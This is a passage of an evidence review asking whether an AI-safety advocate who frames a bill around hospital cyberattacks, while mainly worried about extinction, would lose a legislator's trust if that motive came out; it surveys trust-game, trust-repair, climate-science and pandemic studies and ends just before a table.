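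Forehand and Grier studied a motive, but nobody in their experiment revealed it to the students afterward. The land negotiation in *Artful Paltering* came closer to testing exposure, since the students there learned about a hidden plan from an envelope. But the buyers had also given misleading answers to a direct question.

Research on secretive managers also gives some support to the idea that people object to concealment itself. Michael Slepian and two colleagues ran two simulated work tasks in which a supervisor either withheld or shared information, then studied 364 employees and 77 supervisors at a marketing consultancy. According to Columbia Business School, employees who felt their leaders were keeping secrets could take it as a breach of trust, and the secrecy mattered far more than the content of the secret. But employees depend on their managers and may feel entitled to the information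 their managers have, while a legislator has no such claim on every visitor's private reasons.

Exposure probably reduces trust more than candor does, but how much more is uncertain. The tobacco survey suggests that the difference can be close to zero when people learn, as a neutral fact, that a motive was left out. It should be larger when the person who reveals the motive also accuses the speaker of hiding it, and larger still when the speaker had claimed a different motive.

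### Profit and public-spirited motives

Most of the hidden motives in these experiments were commercial and, like the doctor's payment, gave the speaker a reason to recommend something that might be bad for the listener. Listeners should therefore lose less trust in the adviser over her motive.

There is some evidence that people dislike selfish motives in particular. Løhre and colleagues describe research by Makov and Newman in which people thought less of environmental programs that also made money for the company than of programs that didn't. Adding a selfish reason seemed to taint the good one. The adviser, by contrast, would be adding one public-spirited reason to another.

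Public-spirited motives can irritate people as well. In a 2013 study by Cramwinckel and colleagues, which Løhre and colleagues also describe, people who refused to eat meat because they thought it was wrong made a worse impression than people who said they didn't like the taste. A moral reason can sound like a criticism of everyone who doesn't share it. A legislator who has never thought about extinction might feel reproached by the adviser's main motive, but not by a remark about hospital computers. Candor would then hurt her standing with him even though her motive is unselfish.

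People also know that software companies want to sell software, so students easily saw through a company that pretended otherwise. But many legislators wouldn't guess that a visitor talking about cyberattacks is mainly afraid of human extinction. These legislators belong in the bottom row of Forehand and Grier's results, where staying silent about a motive works better than disclosing it, unless someone else exposes it.

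Under the inconsistency hypothesis, it matters whether the adviser states a motive or only makes an argument. "Criminals are using AI to break into hospitals" is an argument, and its truth doesn't depend on her motive. "I'm here because of the hospitals" is a claim about her motive, and her own essay contradicts it. The companies in the experiment had stated their aims, so the penalty they suffered applies most directly to the second statement. If she makes only the argument, the lobbyist has less to contradict, although the legislator may not remember afterward which of the two she said.

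## Trust games and trust repair after deception

How much an exposed motive hurts the adviser depends partly on whether the legislator comes to trust her again. She may need his help with another bill next year, and a month of distrust would matter much less than a lasting reputation for dishonesty. In experiments on trust repair, participants usually lose money to a partner or judge someone accused of misconduct.

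### A partner who makes false promises

In a trust game, one player decides whether to hand money to another player, who may keep it. In the version that Schweitzer and colleagues used, the first player gets $6 in each round and has three options:

- Take all $6 and leave the partner nothing.
- Take $3 and give the partner $3.
- Pass the whole $6 to the partner. It triples to $18, and the partner decides whether to return $0, $6, $9, $12 or $18.

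Someone who passes the money is betting that the partner will return more than $6.

All 262 participants were first players, and they played seven rounds with what they thought was a real person. In fact the researchers had scripted the partner, who returned nothing in rounds 1 and 2 and $9 in every later round. Participants found out what the partner had chosen even in rounds when they kept their money, so everyone saw identical behavior. Only the handwritten messages differed:

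- Before each of the first two rounds, half of the participants read a false promise that the partner would return $12. The other half got no message.
- Before round 3, participants read an apology, a promise to return $9 in every round from then on, both, or neither.

At first, the false promises made people more likely to pass their money. Among people who got no message before round 3, those who had read the false promises passed 71 percent of the time in the first two rounds, compared with 45 percent for the others. The next table shows how often each group passed once the partner started returning $9.

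| Message before round 3 | Rounds 3–6, no earlier lie | Rounds 3–6, earlier lie | Long-run estimate, no earlier lie | Long-run estimate, earlier lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 36% | 89% | 52% |
| Apology | 62% | 39% | 92% | 58% |
| Promise | 85% | 47% | 90% | 60% |
| Apology and promise | 79% | 50% | 86% | 73% |

The figures for rounds 3 to 6 show what people did and are calculated from the average earnings in the paper. The long-run estimates come from a statistical model that fits a curve to each group's choices and extends it past the end of the experiment.

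For people who got no later message, the model also estimates that the false promises raised passing by 35 percentage points in round 2 and made no difference in round 3, after the partner had cheated everyone twice. People who had read the promises were 15 points less likely to pass in round 4, 30 in round 5 and 36 in round 6, and the gap levels off at 37 points. So the lie held back the recovery of trust but didn't worsen the initial collapse.

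Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust harmed by deception never fully recovers. They extrapolate this from a few rounds of play, and the margin of error runs from about 4 points to 70. When the liar apologized and made a new promise, the estimated long-run gap was only 12 points, although the groups were small enough that this could be chance. The final survey is firmer evidence. After the partner had behaved well for five straight rounds, people who got no later message rated the partner's trustworthiness at 3.48 out of 7 if they had heard no lie and 2.21 if they had (d = 0.9).

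A new promise helped much less after a lie. According to the model, it raised passing in round 3 by 58 points among people who had heard no lie, but by only about 7 among those who had. Its benefit was also temporary, because people who got no promise soon learned from the partner's behavior. The apology alone had no clear effect, but it was for taking too much money and didn't mention the false promises. An adviser who apologizes to the legislator for "any confusion" would make a similar mistake.

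The lie eventually cost the liar money too. Averaged across all the later messages, a partner who made false promises would have earned $12.10 per round in the first two rounds, while one who didn't would have earned $8.53. In the next four rounds, the liar would have earned $3.95 per round and the other partner $6.48. By the end of round 6, the liar would have been about $3 behind. A lobbyist who needs a single vote might still gain from lying, but the adviser expects to return every session.

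This experiment probably exaggerates what the adviser would lose by leaving out a motive. Everyone's partner took their money, so it shows what a lie adds to a betrayal, and nobody met a partner who lied and then treated them well. Her position would be closer to the liar's if she had assured the legislator that she wanted nothing beyond the reporting law, then came back to ask for a halt to AI development. People who read the false promises also passed more often in the first two rounds and so lost more money, which may explain some of their later distrust. (On the other hand, people who passed more in the early rounds also tended to pass more later.)

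In another respect, the experiment overstates how easily trust recovers. Participants kept seeing how the partner behaved even when they refused to pass, whereas a legislator who has stopped taking the adviser's calls won't notice that the adviser has become more forthcoming.

### Apology or denial

The adviser could respond to the lobbyist's email by apologizing or denying wrongdoing. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) found that the better response depends on whether people see the violation as one of integrity (dishonesty or bad principles) or competence (a lack of skill or knowledge).

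Students played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant and watched a video of an applicant's interview. The recruiter told her that references from her last job had accused her of filing a tax return that understated a client's income. She had allegedly done this either because she didn't know the tax code well enough or on purpose, depending on the version. She then either took responsibility, apologized and promised it wouldn't happen again, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics.

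In the first study, 200 students never learned whether the accusation was true. In the second, 444 students also read a ruling from the state accounting board that found the accused woman guilty or cleared her. They rated her from 1 to 7.

| Accusation and response | Integrity, no ruling | Integrity, guilty | Integrity, cleared | Would hire, guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't know the rules, apologized | 5.32 | 4.60 | 5.34 | 4.21 |
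| Didn't know the rules, denied it | 4.27 | 2.62 | 5.07 | 2.85 |
| Did it on purpose, apologized | 2.73 | 2.63 | 3.39 | 4.07 |
| Did it on purpose, denied it | 4.39 | 2.72 | 5.30 | 2.82 |

Without a ruling, the applicant seemed more honest if she apologized when the issue was a mistake, or denied it when the issue was cheating. Kim and colleagues explain this by how people judge character. People assume that someone who performs well once has the ability to do it, and that a single failure could just be a bad day. But they also assume that dishonest people often behave well when it suits them and that honest people don't cheat, so one dishonest act seems to prove that someone is dishonest. An apology for a mistake therefore concedes little about the applicant's ability, while an apology for cheating confirms that she is dishonest.

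Even the better response usually left some damage. In a pilot study with other students, the applicant's integrity rating was 5.11 before the recruiter accused her of deliberate cheating and 2.14 right after. In the first study, the rating was 4.39 after a denial and 2.73 after an apology.

The board's ruling made denial much riskier. When the board found that the applicant had made a mistake, a false denial lowered her integrity rating from 4.60 to 2.62, about the same as if she had cheated on purpose. When the board found that she had cheated, students thought she was equally dishonest whether she had denied it or confessed, but they were much less willing to hire her if she had denied it.

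Neither study included an applicant who gave no response. A follow-up, *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007), tested the equivalent of "no comment," where the accused person neither confirms nor denies the accusation. After an integrity violation, this was a poor response, and so was an apology.

### How a legislator would read the omission

Every student in Kim's experiments heard about the same faulty tax return, but their opinion of the applicant depended heavily on why they thought she had filed it. Similarly, the legislator would have to decide why the adviser never mentioned extinction.

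The legislator is likely to see it as a matter of integrity. She must have known her own motive, and her essay shows she could explain it. If she wrote about extinction for one audience and talked to him about hospitals, the obvious explanation is that she chose her reasons for their effect. The lobbyist will presumably encourage him to see it that way. But a legislator who thinks honest visitors leave out motives all the time may not see a violation at all.

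She may be able to explain the omission as a failure of competence. Perhaps she wrongly assumed that he cared only about infrastructure, or planned to mention extinction and ran out of time. If so, she can apologize for poor judgment, and Kim's results suggest that this would restore some trust. Inventing such an excuse would be a bad idea, because an old email about her strategy for the meeting could expose that too.

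An adviser choosing between apology and denial could deny either that extinction is her main concern or that she hid her views. If she denies the first, her essay will contradict her, with the same effect as the board's guilty verdict. The second denial may be true, for instance if her essays are on her organization's website and he never asked. Once the board had cleared the applicant of deliberate cheating, students rated her integrity at 5.30 if she had denied it and 3.39 if she had apologized. An adviser who hasn't deceived anyone could therefore hurt herself by confessing to deception, and would do better to say exactly what she left out and why.

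Denial doesn't always backfire when there is proof of wrongdoing. Fuoli et al. (2017) tested responses to an accusation against a company and found that, even when the evidence was strong, denial did more than an apology to restore the company's reputation for integrity and concern for others. It was also no worse at restoring people's willingness to trust the company. This contradicts Kim's hiring results, but the benefit of denial may be short-lived. People may also find it easier to doubt evidence about a large company than to doubt an essay with the adviser's name on it.

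### Lies that help the listener

Levine and Schweitzer's experiments on helpful lies are the best evidence that deception doesn't have to damage trust. In the first, a sender saw that a coin had landed on heads, then told the participant it was heads or tails. The participant had to name the side that had come up, and usually believed the sender. If the participant was right, the sender received $2 and the participant got nothing. If the participant was wrong, the sender received $1.75 and the participant got $1. By lying, the sender gave up 25 cents so that the participant could have a dollar.

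The participants learned all of this afterward, then played a trust game with the same sender. Fifty-six percent of those who had heard the lie passed their money, compared with 32 percent of those who had heard the truth. The pattern held when people only read about a lie told to someone else (39 versus 21 percent), and when the lie also earned the liar a little extra (59 versus 36 percent).

The adviser might see herself in that sender, since she believes she left something out for the legislator's own good. The last result suggests that he might forgive her even if the bill also helps her career. But the findings apply to her case only if the truth would have left him worse off, he agrees that she helped him, and he wants the kind of trust that the game measured.

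The truthful sender in the coin game was selfish, since telling the truth left the participant with nothing. To separate honesty from selfishness, Levine and Schweitzer ran a version in which the truth could also be the generous choice. Participants then passed their money about equally often to senders who told a helpful lie (48 percent) and those who told a helpful truth (47 percent). Only about a quarter passed it to selfish senders, whether or not those senders had lied. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their trust in liars slightly lower than their trust in truth-tellers (3.05 versus 3.46), although a larger experiment found no such difference between helpful liars and helpful truth-tellers. On this evidence, the adviser, who means well whether or not she mentions extinction, would gain no trust by leaving it out and might lose a little.

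It is also harder to tell whether the adviser helped. Participants in the coin game could see how much each person had gained, and everyone agrees that a dollar is better than nothing. The benefit of the reporting law depends on how dangerous AI is and whether the law would reduce the danger. Levine and Schweitzer acknowledge that liars and the people they lie to may disagree about whether a lie was kind. They cite research by Wang and Murnighan in which some lies meant to help, such as a lie to a medical patient, seemed uncaring and reduced trust. This is a serious problem for strategic framing because advocates are most tempted to use it on people who don't believe in the danger, and those people are the least likely to feel grateful when they find out.

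Passing money in a trust game mostly shows whether people think a partner is kind. Levine and Schweitzer invented another game to test whether people would take a partner's word. The partner claimed the amount of money in a jar of coins was odd or even. Participants could rely on the claim, which earned them $1.50 if it was true and nothing if it was false, or pay 50 cents to check it and be sure of earning $1. Beforehand, they learned that the partner had either told four lies that helped other people or told the truth four times at other people's expense.

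| What participants did | Partner had told helpful lies | Partner had told harmful truths |
|---|---|---|
| Passed money in the trust game | 57% | 40% |
| Relied on the claim about the jar | 37% | 57% |

People were more willing to give the helpful liar their money but less willing to believe what the liar said. The legislator needs to be able to believe the adviser, because he can't easily find out whether AI really played a part in a hospital break-in, and having his staff check takes time. If he discovers that she shaped the conversation for his benefit, he may like her as much as before but still have someone else check her next briefing. His trust in what she says might drop less than trust in the experiment's liars did, since they had lied four times and she told him only true things.

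### Other ways to repair trust

People often try to repair broken trust with money. Haesevoets, Reinders Folmer and Van Hiel (2015), in *Is Trust for Sale?*, found that this works much better after incompetence than after dishonesty. In their first study, 127 Americans read about a person who had cost someone $100 through either lack of skill or insincere behavior, and rated their trust in that person from 1 to 7.

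| Compensation | Trust after a lack of skill | Trust after insincere behavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 | 1.37 |
| $100 | 5.03 | 1.93 |
| $150 | 5.42 | 1.84 |

Their second study is closer to an exposed framing, because the lie concerned a person's reasons. In a Belgian laboratory, 137 students watched what they thought was another student solving math puzzles, first to earn money for himself and then to earn money for a partner. In one version he did badly both times. In the other he solved every puzzle for himself and only a few for the partner. Either way, he told the partner he was bad at this kind of task, which was true in the first version and a lie in the second. Both players then saw his real scores, and he paid the partner nothing, €3 to cover the loss, or €9.

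The watching students then chose whether to do an unrelated task with him or with the partner. Paying compensation made them more willing to choose him if he had told the truth about being bad at puzzles. If he had lied, paying made no difference, even when he paid three times what the partner had lost. But in that case he had also put in less effort when someone else stood to benefit, so the students may have been reacting to that as well as to the lie.

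The adviser hasn't cost the legislator any money, so she has nothing to repay, and generosity may not help her if he thinks she was dishonest. For instance, offering him a free staff briefing on hospital security wouldn't answer his question about why she came.

An explanation might help repair trust. *To justify or excuse?* is a meta-analysis of 54 samples on how people react to explanations for decisions. It finds that excuses work better than justifications. Someone who makes an excuse denies full responsibility, while someone who offers a justification accepts it but argues that she was right. An adviser who tells the legislator that the stakes were too high to risk losing his vote is justifying herself and also confirming that she managed him. The finding concerns fairness and people's responses rather than trust after a lie, and there doesn't seem to be a meta-analysis of trust repair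 after deception.

Later experiments have partly supported Kim's advice about apologies. Fuoli et al. note that experiments on trust between individuals have consistently found that people in some situations lose more trust by apologizing than by denying. In one of these experiments, groups judged the accused person more harshly than individuals did, unless the response suited the violation. That could matter if the adviser has to explain herself to a committee. But in a pilot study about misconduct in sport, the choice between apology and denial didn't depend on the type of violation.

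Other research suggests that the early experiments may have underestimated apologies because they tested fairly minimal ones. *A cognitive process model of trust repair* (2020) reports two experiments in which extensive apologies, compensation and structural changes raised trust by making people think the problem was less likely to happen again. In a study of 298 Americans, Rhodes, Yamaguchi and Clarke (2025), in *Risk and Reward*, found that organizations regained more trust when their apologies also discussed achieving something better or preventing further harm than when they only expressed regret. Whether an apology is written or spoken may also matter. Gao and Yan (2022), in *Verbal or Written?*, found that written apologies worked better after integrity violations and spoken ones after competence violations.

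These findings are more useful to the adviser than the comparison of apology and denial, since she can't honestly deny what is in her essay. She could write to the legislator that extinction is her main concern and that she should have told him so, then put that concern in the first paragraph of every briefing from then on. The change in her briefings would give him something to check, much as the partner's $9 returns did in the trust game.

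When a legislator discovers an omission may affect how he reacts to it. In *When Trust Backfires*, Vogt, Watabe and Komiya (2014) had pairs of people play a game in which each could cooperate or take advantage of the other. People who started out with little trust were more forgiving of an early betrayal than people who started out trusting, but less forgiving of a betrayal that came after they had built a relationship. If legislators behave similarly, one who is wary of lobbyists might forgive an omission he discovers in the first month, but if he discovers it after two years of working together, his trust could be much harder to repair.

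## Evidence from climate science and the pandemic

Climate scientists and health officials resemble the adviser more than a defendant or a cigarette maker does. They warn of a danger, often favor a particular policy, and usually have little money at stake. Researchers have tested how audiences judge such experts who advocate openly or admit inconvenient facts. The effects of an exposure are harder to study, and most of the evidence comes from the controversies over climate scientists' leaked emails and the early advice against wearing masks.

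### Scientists who take a side

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested whether advocacy makes a climate scientist less credible. Jacobs, in *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, describes their experiment, which they published in 2017. The 1,235 American participants read a short biography of Dave Wilson, an invented expert. Some read that he was a climate scientist, others that he was a television station's chief meteorologist. Each person then read one of six Facebook posts, in which Wilson did one of the following:

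- reported a recent finding about carbon dioxide levels
- also described the risks and impacts of climate change
- discussed the pros and cons of two policies
- urged action without saying which action
- called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants
- called for more nuclear power plants

Participants rated Wilson's credibility and said whether they thought science or personal politics motivated him. Only the nuclear post made him less credible. Most of the advocacy posts also had no significant effect on trust in climate scientists in general.

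The experiment could have missed a small loss. About 200 people read each post, which gave the researchers roughly an even chance of detecting a drop of d = 0.2. Wilson's advocacy was also mild. *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*, written by a member of the team for The Conversation, explains that participants saw a post promoting an interview but not the interview itself, and that they rated all of his statements as more scientific than political. The researchers didn't test the bolder forms of advocacy mentioned in Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*, such as op-eds, rallies and civil disobedience.

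The nuclear result may be the most relevant to the adviser. Just over half of Americans opposed new nuclear plants at the time, so some readers probably disliked the proposal itself. But Kotcher and his colleagues also suggest that readers may have suspected Wilson of using climate change as an excuse to expand nuclear power. If so, he lost credibility because his stated reason looked like a pretext, even though nobody had exposed any other motive. A legislator could also see the adviser's cyberattack argument as a pretext.

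*Controversy matters*, by Beall, Myers and colleagues, followed this up with scientists who discussed flu, marijuana, climate change or severe weather. Taking a position raised the scientist's credibility in some cases and lowered it in one. Part of the effect depended on whether people thought the scientist wanted to serve the public or persuade it.

NAAEE's *Perceived Motives of Scientists Affect Believability of Climate Science* summarizes a 2012 experiment by Rabinovich and colleagues, in which people responded better to a climate scientist whose text, whether informative or persuasive, matched the role they expected scientists to play. An adviser who asks a legislator for a meeting to argue for a bill meets his expectations when she argues for it. She is worse off making the same argument if she has offered him a neutral security briefing.

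In a more recent experiment, advocacy slightly raised a scientist's credibility. Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, had 996 Dutch adults read a professor's text about replacing garden tiles with plants. One version gave only the facts, while in the other the professor added that everyone should get rid of their tiles and that he had removed his own. Average credibility was between 5.1 and 5.3 out of 7 in every group, and the advocate scored higher by a d of about 0.18. The gain was mostly in how sensitive people thought he was, and they found him no more trustworthy than the neutral professor. Almost nobody objects to plants, though, and the advocate's text was also more personal, so the gain may not have come from advocacy.

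Within that average, advocacy also had small opposite effects, raising the professor's credibility among people who were worried about climate change and lowering it among people who weren't. The second group is the one an adviser would hope to win over with strategic framing.

According to Lancaster University's *Insight into scientific advocacy on climate change*, a review of this literature by Finnerty, Sachisthal and colleagues (2026) found no consistent evidence that advocacy strengthens or weakens scientists' credibility, and the effects that did appear were modest. The adviser can therefore expect to lose little credibility by saying openly that she wants a law. This does not extend to her belief about extinction, because in these experiments an unpopular position damaged credibility more than advocacy did. None of the experiments included a scientist who hid a position and got caught.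 The closest evidence is a finding by Attari and colleagues, cited by van Sebille and colleagues, that scientists became much less credible when people learned that they had large carbon footprints.

### Vaccine messages that admit drawbacks

In preregistered experiments, Petersen and colleagues found that disclosing a COVID-19 vaccine's drawbacks lowered acceptance but raised trust. They compared vague, reassuring messages about the vaccine with messages that disclosed its good or bad features. The vague messages also left people more inclined to believe conspiracy theories.

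Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* argues that openness secures long-term trust, which would matter for revaccination or the next health crisis. That is plausible, but the experiments measured trust right after people had read a message. They didn't follow people given vague reassurance to see how their trust changed once they learned what it had left out.

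In one experiment, 328 British adults heard a government representative describe how well a vaccine worked, either with certainty or with an admission of uncertainty. Everyone then received conflicting information. Trust in the government and intention to get vaccinated fell further among those who had heard the confident version (d = 0.34 for both). These figures measure the size of the drop, not the final level, so trust may have fallen further in that group only because the confident version had raised it more at first. In a larger experiment with 2,165 people, giving a range instead of a single number for a vaccine's safety and effectiveness did not reduce belief in the statistics or willingness to be vaccinated.

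Other results are less favorable to openness. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines, who found transparent and nontransparent messages equally trustworthy. Yet almost 35 percent said that scientists' and politicians' communication about COVID-19 had made them more skeptical of vaccines in general, and about 61 percent of that group felt that key information had been missing. People may notice missing information more easily when they look back over a whole campaign than when they read one message. Or they may have cited it as a respectable reason for doubts they already had.

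A British trial from April 2021 suggests that doubters can respond well to candor. The trial, described by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, compared persuasive vaccine messages with versions rewritten to present benefits, risks and uncertainties evenly. Overall, people trusted both kinds about equally, but those who were neutral or negative about the vaccine trusted the balanced messages slightly more.

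The vaccine results apply more directly to the law's drawbacks, such as what it would cost companies to comply, than to the adviser's motive. Her motive, unlike a vaccine's side effects, isn't a drawback of what she recommends. Her stories about hospital break-ins are also specific, so the legislator is less likely to sense that something is missing than a reader of a vague reassurance. Admitting the law's drawbacks might lose her some support for the bill, but would probably make the legislator trust her more.

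### The leaked climate emails

In November 2009, someone broke into a server at the University of East Anglia's Climatic Research Unit and posted more than a thousand emails and other documents online. In one email, the unit's director, Phil Jones, told the climate scientist Michael Mann about a "trick" to "hide the decline." The decline was in temperatures estimated from certain tree rings, which had stopped matching thermometer readings in recent decades, but critics took the phrase to mean that the scientists were concealing a fall in actual temperatures. Opponents of climate policy called the affair "Climategate," and news outlets around the world covered it.

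*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2012) uses two national surveys. The first covered 2,164 Americans in the fall of 2008. The second covered another 1,001 between December 24, 2009, and early January 2010, about a month after the Climategate story reached the mainstream news. The paper also reports figures from May 2011.

| Share of Americans who | Fall 2008 | Turn of 2010 | May 2011 |
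|---|---|---|---|
| Trust scientists on global warming | 83% | 74% | 76% |
| Think global warming is happening | 71% | 57% | 64% |
| Think humans are the main cause | 57% | 47% | 47% |
| Are worried about it | 63% | 50% | 52% |

In the second survey, 29 percent of respondents had heard of the emails, and about a quarter of all adults had followed the story at least a little. Of those who had followed it, 53 percent said it had made them trust climate scientists less, 43 percent said it had made no difference, and 5 percent said it had made them trust scientists more. By this measure, the leak reduced trust in the scientists among roughly 13 percent of American adults.

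That figure may not explain the whole nine-point fall in trust, because the two figures measure different things. Somebody who already distrusted scientists in 2008 could say that the emails had reduced their trust further without changing the percentage of people who trusted scientists. People are also not very good at knowing what changed their minds, and some will say that a scandal reduced their trust because they disapprove of the scientists anyway.

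Trust in other sources had also fallen. Between the two surveys, the share of Americans who trusted the mainstream news media on global warming dropped by 11 points, and the share who trusted television weather reporters dropped by 10, though neither group had written the emails. Trust in scientists fell no more than trust in these two groups, which suggests a broader cause.

Leiserowitz and colleagues discuss several other possible causes of the decline. Unemployment had risen sharply, news coverage of climate change had fallen well below its 2007 level, and the second survey followed an unusually cold and snowy December. Other pollsters had also found belief in global warming falling months before the emails were leaked. Leiserowitz and colleagues still conclude that the leak deepened the decline and helps explain the loss of trust. That conclusion is reasonable, but their surveys can't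 show how much of the decline the leak caused.

It is also unclear how long the damage lasted. By May 2011, belief that global warming was happening had regained about half of what it had lost. Trust in scientists had risen by only two points, within the margin of error. But journalists had also reported mistakes in a major report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, so the emails may not be what kept trust down.

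Some of the damage reached people who influence others. Researchers surveyed American television meteorologists, whom many viewers rely on for information about the climate, and concluded that the emails had undermined the meteorologists' belief in global warming and possibly their trust in climate scientists. Legislators similarly rely on committee staff, who are more likely than the legislators to read an essay that a lobbyist sends.

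### What the inquiries found

Several inquiries cleared the scientists of fabricating data. Pennsylvania State University, where Mann worked, cleared him of all four charges it considered. In Britain, a review led by Muir Russell, a former senior civil servant, found that the rigor and honesty of Jones and his colleagues as scientists were not in doubt.

Russell's team did criticize them for a lack of openness, particularly in how they handled requests for information. It also found that a graph they had supplied for a 1999 report was misleading. They had cut off the tree-ring data where it stopped matching the thermometers, then joined it to thermometer readings, without making this plain. The reviewers objected only to the failure to explain these steps, not to the steps themselves. The adviser could likewise have a sound argument for the law and still face fair criticism for what she left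 unexplained.

Most people who followed the story had made up their minds before any of these findings came out. In the survey at the turn of 2010, 69 percent of them agreed that scientists had changed their results to make global warming look worse, and 66 percent agreed that scientists had conspired to suppress research they disagreed with. The inquiries reported later that year, but trust in scientists had barely changed by May 2011.

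In the hiring experiments by Kim and colleagues, an accountant who denied cheating seemed much more honest to students once a state board had cleared her. But every student read the board's ruling. Outside a laboratory, an accusation usually gets more attention than an acquittal, and people who believed the accusation may not trust the investigators. An adviser whose private emails leak can't count on people judging her fairly later. A note to a colleague such as "lead with hospitals, he won't buy extinction" would be hard to explain, even if she fully believed the hospital argument.

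### The advice against masks

The mask controversy is harder to classify, because officials gave one of their reasons from the start. On February 29, 2020, the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks. He wrote that masks did not effectively protect the general public and that a shortage among health workers would put everyone at risk. On March 8, Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease expert, said on *60 Minutes* that people had no reason to walk around with a mask. He said that a mask might block a droplet but didn't give the protection people imagined, and he agreed that public demand could cause a shortage for those who needed masks.

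Some listeners noticed a tension between the two claims right away. In the *New York Times* on March 17, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci asked why health workers needed masks so badly if masks didn't protect people.

On April 3, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reversed the advice and recommended cloth face coverings in public, citing new evidence that people without symptoms were spreading the virus. In June, Fauci told the financial news site TheStreet that public health experts had been concerned about saving scarce masks for health workers. Officials also said they had since learned more about how well cloth coverings worked. Critics concluded from Fauci's remark and the earlier claims that officials had lied about masks to protect the supply.

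His private correspondence suggests otherwise, at least in his own case. In 2021, journalists obtained thousands of his emails through public records requests. In one, dated February 5, 2020, he told an acquaintance, former health secretary Sylvia Burwell, who was about to travel, that a typical drugstore mask was not very effective at keeping out the virus and that he didn't recommend wearing one. He later gave the public the same advice. This doesn't prove that every official was sincere, or that worries about supply didn't influence how they read uncertain evidence.

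Disclosing the mask shortage didn't protect the officials. It gave people a reason to doubt the claim that masks didn't work, and the doubt grew when the claim changed. The adviser could have the same problem if she is candid about her concern that AI could cause extinction but overstates how often AI has helped criminals hack hospitals. When her numbers turn out to be wrong, the legislator will already know why she might have wanted to inflate them.

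Polls don't show an immediate collapse in trust. In late April 2020, about three weeks after the reversal, the Pew Research Center found that 43 percent of Americans had a great deal of confidence in medical scientists, up from 35 percent in 2019. The share rose from 37 to 53 percent among Democrats and stayed at about a third among Republicans. People often rally around authorities early in a crisis, which could have hidden any damage from the mask advice.

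Trust in Fauci fell later, mostly among Republicans. The health policy organization KFF asked Americans in April and September 2020 whether they trusted him to provide reliable information about the coronavirus. The share who did fell from 77 to 48 percent among Republicans and rose from 80 to 86 percent among Democrats. Members of both parties had received the same advice about masks, so the reversal of that advice can't explain this split on its own. Over those months, President Trump and his allies publicly criticized Fauci, and the parties fought over lockdowns, school closures and mask mandates. Republicans may also have heard about the reversal more often than Democrats did, and in harsher terms. A poll that measures only trust in Fauci can't separate these explanations.

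### Who hears about an exposure, and who believes it

The response to the climate emails was just as lopsided. Among people who followed the story, 80 percent of conservatives said it had reduced their trust in climate scientists, compared with 9 percent of liberals. Leiserowitz and colleagues found that ideology and party accounted for 37 percent of the variation in lost trust, while two broader outlooks, individualism and egalitarianism, accounted for 47 percent. Strong individualists, who tend to oppose government intervention, were the most likely to lose trust, and egalitarians were the most likely to keep it. A few liberals and egalitarians said they trusted the scientists more, perhaps because they saw them as victims of an attack.

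Leiserowitz and colleagues attribute this to motivated reasoning, in which people look for flaws in evidence they dislike and accept evidence that suits them. The emails were ambiguous enough for both sides to do so. Differences in exposure probably widened the gap, because climate skeptics spread the story through their own websites and media. People who already doubted the scientists were therefore more likely to hear about it, and to hear the most damaging interpretation. Comparing people who followed the story with people who didn't would mix the effect of the emails with these earlier differences. To isolate the effect, researchers would have had to choose at random who heard about the emails.

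Exposure can do an advocate considerable harm, even though most of the lost trust was among people who had less of it to begin with. In Kotcher's experiment, conservatives found Wilson less credible than other people did even when he only reported a finding. But 77 percent of Republicans trusted Fauci in April 2020, so an expert can have a good deal of trust to lose among people who later turn against him. Advocates also need some of those people. If the adviser's allies already support the reporting law, the bill may depend on a few skeptical legislators. She is most tempted to talk only about hospitals with them, but they are also the legislators a rival lobbyist will contact first and the least likely to give her the benefit of the doubt.

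## Evidence from AI safety advocacy

When researchers asked Americans which messages about AI would move them to act, messages about extinction ranked last. That is a reason to talk about something else, but the researchers didn't measure whether advocates lose trust by mentioning extinction, or by leaving it out and getting caught. The evidence on exposed motives comes from public controversies, mostly about AI companies rather than independent advocates like the adviser.

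### Extinction against five other themes

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages with 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. The team came from the Centre for Future Generations, the agency Blue State and the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risks. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk (including human extinction).

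Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

Jobs was the highest-scoring theme on average, and children also did well. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, particularly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk scored lowest. According to the paper's abstract, it came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was worst or second-worst for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

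This method only ranks themes against each other, so one has to finish last, and someone who would sign a petition about all 18 messages could give the same answers as someone who would sign none. Respondents were also predicting their own behavior. Focus groups suggest some caution about the winning theme, because participants worried a lot about their jobs but rarely connected this to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

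The results offer little evidence about the adviser's choice. Cyberattacks were not among the six themes, so the test doesn't show that her hospital stories would work better than a warning about extinction. The researchers also didn't test a message that mentions extinction briefly and then focuses on another danger, as a candid adviser could.

### Whether extinction crowds out other concerns

Some critics fear that extinction warnings distract people from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the first half of 2024. Half of the participants in the second experiment were British, and everyone else was American.

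Participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in style. The next table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed people's ratings. An asterisk marks a change that remained significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses, and a dash means the paper gives no result.

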